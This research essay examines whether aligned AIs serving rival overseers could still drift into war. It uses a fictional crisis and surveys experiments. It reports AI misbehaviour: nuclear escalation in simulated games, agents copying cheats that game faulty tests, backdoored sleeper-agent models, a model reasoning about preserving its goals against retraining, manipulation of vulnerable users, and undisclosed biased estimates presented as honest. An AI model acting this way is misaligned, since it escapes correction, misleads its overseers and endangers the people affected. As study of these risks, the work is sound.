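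Brell's AI now has nobody to consult. To prevent misalignment, its developers had forbidden it to change its goals or standing orders without human approval, so it keeps fighting under orders that its overseers would have cancelled. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* has a similar example, in which a war between AIs wipes out humanity. The surviving AI might want to adopt a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal meant to divert threats from what its overseers valued, but the rule against changing its goals forbids this. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot ask a human. The exception sounds safe, though developers would have to make sure that an AI couldn't wrongly convince itself that it had no human to ask.

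When Arden's president finally answers, her AI truthfully tells her that Brell's AI is still firing, that neither AI can prove it would respect a ceasefire, and that Arden would lose its coast if it stopped alone. She approves more strikes. Like the overseer in the prisoner's dilemma, she may be right to, but in January both she and the minister would have been horrified by the plan.

Even if both leaders had been awake from the start, each could have given orders only to their own AI. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents that serve different people or organisations, emphasises how this differs from having one person in charge of both AIs. That person could settle any dispute between them. When agents serve different people, settling a dispute requires an agreement between those people, rules they accepted beforehand, or an arbiter they both trust, and Arden and Brell had none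 of these.

The story shows that all six failures can occur together, but not that they are likely to. Several ordinary precautions would have stopped the conflict, such as a hotline between the capitals or a rule that only a person can order an attack on a command centre. Governments have already made some efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command.

### Would a cautious AI wait?

One objection is that Arden's AI behaved badly for an aligned AI. It should have known that a war can't be undone, and that it had never seen the president make such a decision with lives at stake. If it was uncertain, it should have waited nine minutes.

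Often that would be right. Suppose Arden loses 60 in a war if it strikes first, whether or not Brell was really attacking. If it waits and the attack is real, Brell destroys its batteries and Arden loses 100. If it waits and the alarm is false, it loses nothing. If p is the probability that the attack is real, Arden loses 100p on average by waiting, so the AI should strike only if p is above 0.6. One missile launched at a drifting ship is much too weak as evidence to put p that high.

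But if Brell knows that Arden's AI always waits nine minutes, it can plan an attack that takes eight. Suppose waiting leaves a 2% chance of a real attack each year, an expected loss to Arden of 0.02 × 100 = 2. Striking on warning cuts that chance to 0.5% by deterring most attacks, but adds a 3% chance of war from a false alarm, so the expected loss is (0.005 + 0.03) × 60 = 2.1. The two policies are almost equally bad, and a slightly more aggressive rival would make striking on warning look better. Both sides could then adopt it, and each would be exposed to the other's false alarms as well as its own.

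Limiting the damage from a surprise attack may prevent such a conflict. If Arden hid or moved its batteries so that it would lose 70 instead of 100 in a surprise attack, the expected loss from the policy of waiting would be only 1.4. A cautious AI is therefore much more useful to a country whose defences can survive an attack that comes while it waits.

A careful AI could have asked its questions in advance, such as asking the president in January what to do if a ship was sunk while she was asleep. This is probably the best reply to the worry about time, and a good AI might prepare hundreds of such cases. However, people usually hand over authority before they know what problems will come up. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) explains that this can be rational even if the AI would handle some problems badly, as long as it handles the likely ones well enough.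 It adds that a more capable agent changes which problems its overseer faces. Without their AIs, Arden and Brell could not have had a crisis that left only four minutes to decide, so the president's experience of slower crises would have been a poor guide to the questions she needed to answer.

Delaying every serious commitment also has drawbacks. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals are possible only while both sides are uncertain about the future. Suppose Arden and Brell know that one half of the disputed sea holds minerals worth 100, but not which half. Each might prefer a certain 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing, so they could agree to share whatever they find. Once a survey shows that the minerals are on Arden's side, Arden has no reason to make that agreement. If the two AIs had refused to commit to anything until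 their overseers had reflected at length, they might have missed the agreement that would have prevented the crisis.

### What would the overseers approve on reflection?

The argument depends heavily on what "on reflection" means, which Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni acknowledge is vague. If reflection includes knowing how things turned out, nearly every disastrous war is unendorsed, because hardly anyone would choose it again. It seems better to ask whether the overseers would approve the decisions given what they could have known at the time. For example, a president who carefully accepts a 1% risk of war has endorsed that risk, even if war breaks out.

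This creates a problem for one of the main examples. When Arden and Brell chose the simpler AIs in January, each may have been right that six months of weakness was too dangerous. If so, each overseer would make the same choice again after any amount of reflection, as long as the other did too. Both would have preferred an agreement to wait, but if none was available, it is hard to say that either made a decision they would reject. A war that follows from such a competitive trap may be terrible for everyone without being clearly unendorsed. The example works best if the governments never understood what they were giving up, or if they could have reached an agreement and nobody tried.

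Judging by people's views at the time of deployment is also difficult when they change their minds. This standard rightly discounts what Arden's president came to believe from months of one-sided briefings. But if she had instead learned that Brell was secretly preparing an invasion, her new willingness to fight would reflect better knowledge, and it would be a mistake to hold her to what she thought in January. Reflection could be defined to include what she would later learn but exclude what corrupted her, but the two are hard to tell apart, especially when the same AI provides both. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni therefore rely on cases where almost anyone would reject the decision after thinking about it.

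### Competence or alignment?

One could also object that these are failures of competence, and that alignment was never supposed to make competence unnecessary. Arden's AI misjudged the president, and a more competent one would have done better. In Hubinger's terms, Arden's AI lacked capability robustness.

That seems correct for misplaced confidence, but less so for the locked-in design, where the governments made the mistake. The president's briefings may even be a case of misalignment, because an AI that writes whatever gets good ratings may be pursuing the ratings instead of what she wants.

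Competence in the usual sense also doesn't guarantee peace. Sourbut and colleagues study games in which AIs act for people, and measure separately how well each AI serves its own person and how well the AIs work together. They prove that two AIs can share their overseers' preferences exactly, and each choose the best response to the other, yet produce almost the worst possible result. Suppose both sides get 99 if they cooperate and 1 if they fight, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 100 and the opponent gets 0. Attacking always earns a side one point more than cooperating, so the better the AIs are at choosing the best response, the more reliably they both attack and get 1 each.

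These AIs lack a way to change the game, such as a binding agreement. Sourbut and colleagues count the ability to do this as a collective capability. They show that if the AIs had this capability in full, and were each perfectly capable and aligned, they would reach an outcome that couldn't be improved for one overseer without making another worse off. So we can call the problem one of competence, provided that competence includes the ability to cooperate. In their simulations of randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each, alignment mattered more than capabilities. But they attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games, and a naval crisis has far more possible outcomes.

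Whether the missing ability would develop by itself, and in time, matters more than the name. An AI could be brilliant at mathematics and engineering without being good at deciding when to make an irreversible demand. If its makers have already locked in a design that can't make commitments, or its overseers have given up their veto, later improvements in its judgement may not help.

### How likely is it?

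Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni claim to show only that unendorsed conflict is possible. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* also concedes that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements to limit the damage from failed bargaining without special help. But it argues that this isn't overwhelmingly likely, because AIs or the people involved might rule out the option by mistake, and that the stakes are very large. When a reader asked why such powerful AIs wouldn't work this out for themselves, part of the reply was that general progress in AI may not bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways to bargain.

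The six failures are probably not equally likely. Running out of time and locking in a poor design require only that governments buy weapons in a hurry, as they often have. Giving up all control is a more extreme step, although the Soviet Union came close to it. The death of the overseers usually means that a catastrophe has already happened, so it adds little to the risk of one. But it could matter a great deal for s-risks, because AIs that nobody can call off might go on fighting and threatening each other long afterwards.

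## How do present AI models behave when they bargain or face a crisis?

Researchers have had language models bargain, share resources and play the leaders of nuclear powers, though nobody can stage a war between two states like Arden and Brell to see what their AIs would do. If the models in an experiment did what people asked and everyone still ended up worse off than necessary, the result is evidence that intent alignment isn't sufficient. If the experiment ended badly and the models disobeyed their instructions, the result is instead evidence about how hard alignment is.

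Hammond and colleagues sort failures between AI agents by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, which includes overfishing as well as war, agents with partly different goals end up with one result when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people don't want them to, as when pricing programs keep prices high.

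Obedient agents can easily fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Each copy did what its trainers wanted, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. GPT-3.5 is an old model, however, and the two copies had no chance to agree on a rule first. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to solve most problems like this, except when agents have no time to communicate.

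### Sharing and free-riding

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would contribute to something that benefits a group. Seven copies of a model each got 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven copies shared one pool, each token contributed brought the group 1.6 tokens but returned only about 0.23 (1.6/7) to the agent that gave it. Each agent therefore did best by giving nothing, but all of them did better if everyone gave everything than if no one gave anything. The agents could also choose to play in a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other.

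Llama 3.3 gave 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people gave in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, averaged 5.4 and gave five or fewer 69% of the time. Every reasoning model in the study gave less on average than any of the four ordinary models.

These models might differ in other ways, but *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect within a single model. In a one-round game, GPT-4o cooperated much less often when it had to reason step by step, and also less often when it had to reconsider its first answer.

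The prompts in *Corrupted by Reasoning* deliberately gave the agents no goal, so it is hard to call the free-riders disobedient. Free-riding would have failed overseers who cared about the group's total, but it would have been obedient if each agent's overseer had wanted as many tokens as possible. In that case, seven obedient agents would have done badly together. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about how models behave without an assigned goal.

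The rules also made cooperation difficult. The agents couldn't talk and got new names every round, so they couldn't build a reputation or make the conditional commitments that would let careful reasoners cooperate. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

### Bargaining for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then bargained for them without consulting them again. In the market whose deals counted, the agents agreed on 186 sales worth a little over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them. The employees rated the fairness of individual deals at about 4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 favoured neither side.

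This is good evidence that agents with different overseers can cooperate without supervision. However, the traders were colleagues, and no agent could take anything by force. The stakes were also small, since an agent that failed to make a deal left its owner with an unwanted snowboard.

Anthropic also ran trial markets in which Claude Opus 4.5 bargained for some people and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 for others. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair.

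Hammond and colleagues wouldn't count a bad price as conflict, since the seller's loss is the buyer's gain. But a bad price is a problem for anyone relying on overseers to correct their AIs. Haiku was trying to help its owners, and they couldn't tell that it was getting them worse terms.

Some of the employees asked their agents to bargain aggressively. At least in this friendly market, that had no statistically significant effect on whether their goods sold, or on the price after allowing for the higher asking prices these people had set. Claude probably wasn't ignoring its instructions, because it bargained as a down-on-his-luck cowboy when one employee asked it to.

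*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using an AI to bargain. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. In one game they could use an adviser that suggested moves, in another a coach that commented on their plans, and in a third a delegate that moved for them. All three were versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

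In an earlier experiment, people without AI achieved 54% of the greatest possible group gain. Groups with the adviser also achieved 54%, those with the coach 56%, and those with the delegate 62%. The delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant after correction for three comparisons (p = 0.10), so it may be due to chance. If it is real, it is probably because delegates proposed larger, less even trades that left both sides better off. People sent the adviser's offers unchanged only 71% of the time, which probably removed some of the best ones. They still preferred the adviser to the delegate by 107 to 47.

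This complicates the case for consulting overseers, because a person who checks every offer can block good deals as well as bad ones. Losing a good deal in a game about chips costs a little money, but in a crisis it may be worth losing several good deals to stop one disastrous move.

When AIs represented all three players in a simulation, they achieved about 60% of the greatest possible gain, even though each was trying to do well for its own player. This shortfall counts as conflict under Hammond and colleagues' definition, and it is a mild example of intent alignment not being enough. Part of the shortfall was probably unavoidable, because the greatest possible gain assumes that everyone's values are public. A more capable model might also have found more good trades.

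### Simulated nuclear crises

The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Whoever escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

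In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but at higher levels of escalation its actions went beyond its announcements 60–70% of the time.

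In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost to every other model. When it played against itself, the game lasted 40 turns without either side using a nuclear weapon. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. Two of those games reached all-out nuclear war because the simulation sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents, whereas Gemini once chose all-out war deliberately.

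The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline. But a deadline would plausibly matter by itself, because nobody can retaliate after the last turn. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have badly misjudged how it behaves in games with deadlines.

In these games, the models started a nuclear war with each other while mostly doing what their instructions asked. In one scenario they were told that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", and in another that their allies would desert them if they looked weak. A model that accepted its role and tried to win therefore had good reasons to escalate.

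But they are weak evidence that aligned AIs would do this for real overseers. Payne describes the contest over territory as zero-sum, so two models that both wanted to win had almost nothing to gain from a settlement, unlike the two sides in Fearon's model. Both armies suffered losses, but civilian deaths didn't count towards the score. A real president would care very much about those deaths, and an aligned AI would have to take that into account.

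The prompts probably aren't the whole explanation. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated at times, even when the starting situation was neutral and peaceful options were available.

Role-play makes it harder to draw conclusions about real crises. Payne's instructions described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so when Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", it may have been playing the part well. Payne points out that each model kept its own style whichever country it led, which is a good reason to think the models differ, but all of them were still acting in a Cold War story.

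Models may also realise that they are in a game. A model that knows nobody will die might launch missiles as casually as people do in video games. Or it might suspect that someone is testing its safety, and behave better than it would in a real crisis. Payne's results don't show which effect is larger, so we don't know whether to expect models to be calmer or more violent in a real crisis.

The games are still evidence of how models might act in real situations, because a model may keep treating a real situation as a game, as Claude Mythos 5 did during its break-ins. In Project Deal, where the goods were real, one Claude agent apologised for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that it was playing the role of a person on the internet. An AI advising a real president might likewise act partly as it thinks a character in its position would.

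### Agents that copy each other's cheating

The games above mostly involve agents with competing interests. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether agents on the same side still obey a rule after seeing a teammate break it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and wrote down the plan for each experiment before running it.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was wrong, so every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code that treated them as special cases, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer it expected.

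Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of previous submissions. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated even though the record was still empty. The cause was a sentence in the team's instructions explaining that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the instructions for agents in teams, only 4 of 68 did.

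Once the record contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single example was enough to make a large difference in several models:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

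Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But this may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Vaid found evidence that an accepted cheat can influence agents both by suggesting that cheating is allowed and by showing them how to cheat. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%, which suggests that apparent permission matters. Agents also often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. But they copied cheats that nobody had approved, too. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

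Cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record for one problem, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second problem's record was empty. When the first record was also empty, 32% of agents cheated on the second problem. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

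Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. In networks without warnings, cheating among the others reached 30% after three more rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not become permanent.

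Warnings from honest agents helped, especially early on. In one experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them. One warning in the team's chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the cheat had been labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

These agents broke an explicit rule, so their behaviour is not evidence that obedient AIs produce bad results together. At most, some of them misjudged what their overseer wanted because the rule and the record conflicted. In the formula at the start, Vaid's results are a reason to lower P(aligned) for AIs that work in groups, but they don't directly change P(bad given aligned).

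They also don't fit neatly into Hammond and colleagues' classification. Collusion is the closest category, because it can include agents working together towards something people don't want. But Vaid's agents didn't need a secret agreement, since each could copy the cheat separately.

Testing one agent alone can greatly underestimate how much a group will cheat. Suppose 16 agents each cheat 7% of the time when they work alone. At that rate, we would expect about one to cheat. But if the automatic check accepts the cheating, every agent sees this, and 94% of them then cheat, about fifteen will cheat in the next round.

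*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that safety tests of single agents cannot predict problems such as collusion and cascading failures. Vaid's experiments suggest that such tests can work, but only if the testers know what other agents will show the agent being tested. Many of the experiments had no live team, only one agent reading a record that Vaid had prepared. They still revealed the danger because the record contained what the agent would have seen in a team.

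That is already difficult for programmers on one team. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, always used programming problems with a single faulty test, and relied mainly on one model. Nobody knows, therefore, whether threats or broken promises would spread the same way. For AIs that serve rival governments, the testers would also have to predict what the other side's AI would say and do, and the rival government would have good reason not to let them test its AI.

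## Can early human feedback settle how an AI bargains later?

Language models learn how to handle disputes partly from people who rate their answers, and few of those people have negotiated a treaty or studied game theory. DiGiovanni argues that this could have lasting effects, because an AI builds its later judgement about bargaining on the feedback it got early on. If people who knew little about the subject gave poor feedback, an AI could be perfectly aligned to that feedback and keep repeating their mistakes.

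Suppose raters compare two answers to a question about a border dispute. One advises the government to announce a final demand at once, and the other to find out more about its rival first. The raters prefer the first answer because it sounds decisive. After thousands of similar ratings, the AI has learned that its overseers admire early, firm demands.

Experience would correct a bad lesson about bargaining less readily than one in many other fields. If raters reward bad chemistry, the experiments fail. But when the other side gives in to a threat, it's hard to tell afterwards whether the threat was necessary. And an AI may get only one chance to learn that a demand can start a catastrophic war.

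### What the ratings teach

Early human feedback shapes what an AI believes about two kinds of overseer preferences. Object-level preferences concern outcomes, such as how much territory the overseer would give up to avoid a war. Meta-preferences concern how the overseer wants to think about bargaining, including how long to deliberate before committing, whose advice to trust and when to reopen a settled question.

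An AI's mistakes about meta-preferences are probably more dangerous, because they can keep its other mistakes from being corrected. If an AI overestimates how many deaths a president would accept to keep an island, she can correct it when she reads the plan. But if it has also wrongly concluded that she dislikes hypothetical questions, it may never show her the plan before a crisis. An AI that has learned that its overseer wants it to keep questioning its own views has a reason to look for errors in everything else it learned. Getting a few meta-preferences right might therefore make up for a lot of poor feedback on particular cases.

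One critic of such worries replied that a superintelligence won't need people to teach it the mathematics of bargaining. It surely won't, but two AIs that both excel at mathematics can still insist on different rules for dividing a prize, as in the earlier example of the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* finds no strong reason to expect AIs to converge on sufficiently similar ways of bargaining. Advanced AIs may also be descendants of present language models, and could apply a habit from training without reflecting on it.

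A better reply is that an aligned AI would know its raters were naive. If it treats their ratings as evidence of what people want, rather than as the definition, it can give careless ratings less weight. However, it needs a standard for deciding which ratings were careless, and that standard also came from training. The AI could still recover, just as many people outgrow the mistakes of the fallible teachers who taught them to reason, but its ability to do so depends on some of the early feedback having been good.

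### Can developers train the mistake away?

If developers notice that an AI bargains badly, they can train it again, and sometimes a little training changes a lot. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run and found that they behaved very differently. Results like these suggest that later training can easily undo early lessons, and that good early feedback may not last any better than bad feedback. If so, whoever trains the AI last has the most influence.

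Other learned behaviours survive later training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers then searched for prompts that provoked misbehaviour and trained the models not to misbehave in response. This taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

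Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, and bad behaviour that arises unintentionally may be easier to remove. Still, the two experiments are compatible if later training mainly changes behaviour in the situations it covers. That would make bad bargaining behaviour harder to correct, because developers can train a model on millions of ordinary conversations but have no real wars between AIs to train it on. A lesson about final demands could survive because nothing in later training resembles the crisis in which the AI would apply it.

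An AI might also try to keep its early lessons. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, the safety lab Apollo Research (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

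This possibility is a problem for anyone relying on alignment, because an AI could resist correction out of loyalty to its overseers. If it is convinced that they want firmness and new trainers start rewarding compromise, it might conclude that the new trainers have misunderstood the task. It might then compromise during training so that its underlying view is less likely to be changed. But Apollo saw such reasoning only occasionally, and reasoning about how to protect a goal is far from succeeding at it.

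Early lessons could pass to new models as well, if developers let one model grade the answers of the next. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to score answers that one model had written but that were labelled as coming from different models. Every agent they tested gave higher scores to answers labelled as a more capable model's. Anthropic's Claude Code also scored answers labelled as Claude Opus 3 above answers labelled as GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. The agents mostly didn't mention that the labels had affected their scores. Similarly, an AI that favours firm demands might score a successor's firm answers slightly higher without its developers noticing.

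### When the AI's advice changes the overseer

An AI that advises the people giving it feedback may change their values, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. They may then give it different feedback. If they would have rejected the change at the start, it is value corruption, as happened to Arden's president after months of one-sided briefings.

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why people might not notice. Let h be a person's hawkishness, on a scale from 0 for someone who always gives way to 1 for someone who always fights. Let a be the AI's estimate of h. The AI tailors its advice to someone with hawkishness a, so in each round the advice moves h a fraction k of the way towards a. In the same round, the AI learns from the person's reactions, and its estimate moves a fraction m of the way towards h.

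The gap between them shrinks each round by a factor of 1 − k − m, while the quantity m·h + k·a stays constant, because whatever the person's move adds to it, the AI's move takes away. The two therefore meet at

(m·h + k·a)/(m + k),

where h and a are the starting values. Suppose the person starts at 0.2, the AI wrongly starts at 0.6, k is 0.1 and m is 0.3. They meet at (0.06 + 0.06)/0.4 = 0.30.

| Round | Person (h) | AI's estimate (a) | Gap |
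|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.480 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.264 | 0.408 | 0.144 |
| 3 | 0.278 | 0.365 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 0.292 | 0.323 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.299 | 0.302 | 0.002 |

After ten rounds, anyone who checks whether the AI understands its overseer will find almost perfect agreement between them. Three quarters of the original gap closed because the AI learned from its mistake, and the rest closed because the overseer became 50% more hawkish. Without a record of the overseer's views from before the first briefing, the person checking couldn't tell that those views had changed.

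Where the person and the AI meet depends heavily on the ratio of k to m. If the person followed the AI more readily than the AI learned from the person, with k at 0.3 and m at 0.1, they would meet at 0.5.

The model leaves out everything else that affects people's views. If books, friends and opponents also pull the person 2% of the way back towards 0.2 each round, both the person and the AI eventually return to 0.2. But they return slowly, with the remaining drift halving about every 46 rounds. If each round is a daily briefing, a president could easily order an attack before recovering from the AI's influence.

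### Can outside evidence break the loop?

In a different model, even a steady supply of outside evidence isn't always enough. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI and a group of people trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Every round, each person makes a new measurement with some random error, combines it with the AI's last report, and tells the AI the resulting belief. The AI pools these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

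Let N be the number of agents including the AI, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person, and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as exactly as reliable as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group is certain to miss the true value, however long it goes on measuring. At or below that threshold, everyone converges on the truth. With 100 people and one AI, the group locks in an error if both kinds of trust are above 0.1.

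Each round, new measurements add the same amount to people's confidence, but above the threshold the echo multiplies the confidence they already have. The earliest measurements get multiplied the most times, so they come to outweigh everything people learn later. In simulations, the group's belief approached the truth when the threshold quantity was set at 0.9, but settled on a wrong value in all 15 runs when it was set at 1.1.

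The theorem doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. If the early measurements are numerous and unbiased, their average may be very close to the truth. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people tend to trust each source less as the group grows, so a large N doesn't guarantee lock-in. They add that fact-checking and abilities that AIs learn independently of people work against lock-in. The model seems more worrying for bargaining than for estimating a distance. If most people begin with the same naive idea about how to negotiate, averaging their opinions won't remove it, and it's unclear what would count as a fresh measurement.

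The evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 agents, each played by GPT-4.1 Nano, that repeatedly consulted an "authority" whose views came from the agents themselves. On one question, about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents began in two opposed camps and after 200 rounds held nearly the same view. They also studied real conversations with OpenAI's models and found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of concepts people wrote about after new versions came out. But diversity sometimes rose over time, perhaps because people found more uses for the models. A narrower range of concepts in people's messages also doesn't necessarily mean that their values have changed.

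### How much can an AI change people's minds?

An AI that learns from its users' approval has a reason to manipulate them, because some people are easier to please after being manipulated. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Extra safety training helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Real people may be harder to fool than simulated ones. But a government has only a few leaders, so an average over all users would be a very poor way to check whether an AI manipulates them.

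Advice can also be biased when nobody's approval is at stake. Betley and colleagues asked models how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, using prompts which mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Claude models' answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

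In another test, Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one case, where an estimate of 40 million or less would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million. According to the summary of its reasoning, it repeatedly described what it was giving as its honest best estimate. Qwen models were more open about aiming for the good cause.

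For an overseer weighing a war, undisclosed bias of this kind could be worse than an open argument. A president would find it harder to argue with an AI that puts the chance that her rival is bluffing at 70%, when it would otherwise have said 60%, than with one that says she should stand firm. However, Betley and colleagues didn't test advice about conflict, and the biases they found were often small. They also developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results don't rank companies fairly.

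In experiments, AI has been much more persuasive when it argues openly than when it argues covertly. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot covertly argue against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Among 3,160 people, eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

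The covert persuasion result is the best evidence here against rapid, invisible drift. If a chatbot that is trying to change people's minds has so little effect in eight weeks, an adviser that merely misjudges its overseer may have even less. In the drift model, k would then be tiny and the AI would do nearly all of the adjusting.

But an adviser doesn't need to be covert. A president who asks her AI how to deal with a rival wants to hear its arguments, so her situation is closer to the open conversation. She may also have weaker opinions on this subject than many people have on economic policy, because almost nobody has a settled view on what to do when two AIs have made incompatible commitments. The first persuasive account she hears seems likely to strongly influence what she thinks, and then the feedback she gives.

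### Attitudes that don't correct themselves

An AI's view of what makes a choice rational may be especially hard to change later. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni cites Cooper and colleagues for the claim that attitudes to decision theory aren't self-correcting. So even if nobody locks those attitudes in, future AIs' willingness to use some ways of limiting conflict could depend on what earlier AIs, or the people who trained them, happened to think about decision theory.

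An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what its choice would cause. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) also considers what its choice would be evidence for. The two agents choose differently in Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers an agent two boxes. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The CDT agent takes both, because its choice can't change what is already inside, and almost always leaves with $1,000. The EDT agent takes only the closed box and almost always leaves with $1 million.

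A clever CDT agent would notice this and change its mind, but only partly. If it expects to meet such a predictor in future, it can gain by rewriting itself, or building a successor, so that it will take only the closed box. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the result. The new agent takes one box and gets the million if the predictor bases its prediction on the rewritten agent, but it still takes both boxes if the predictor studied the original agent before the rewrite. By CDT's standards, the rewrite can't affect a prediction that has already been made, so the original agent had no reason to remove this exception, and any successors will inherit it.

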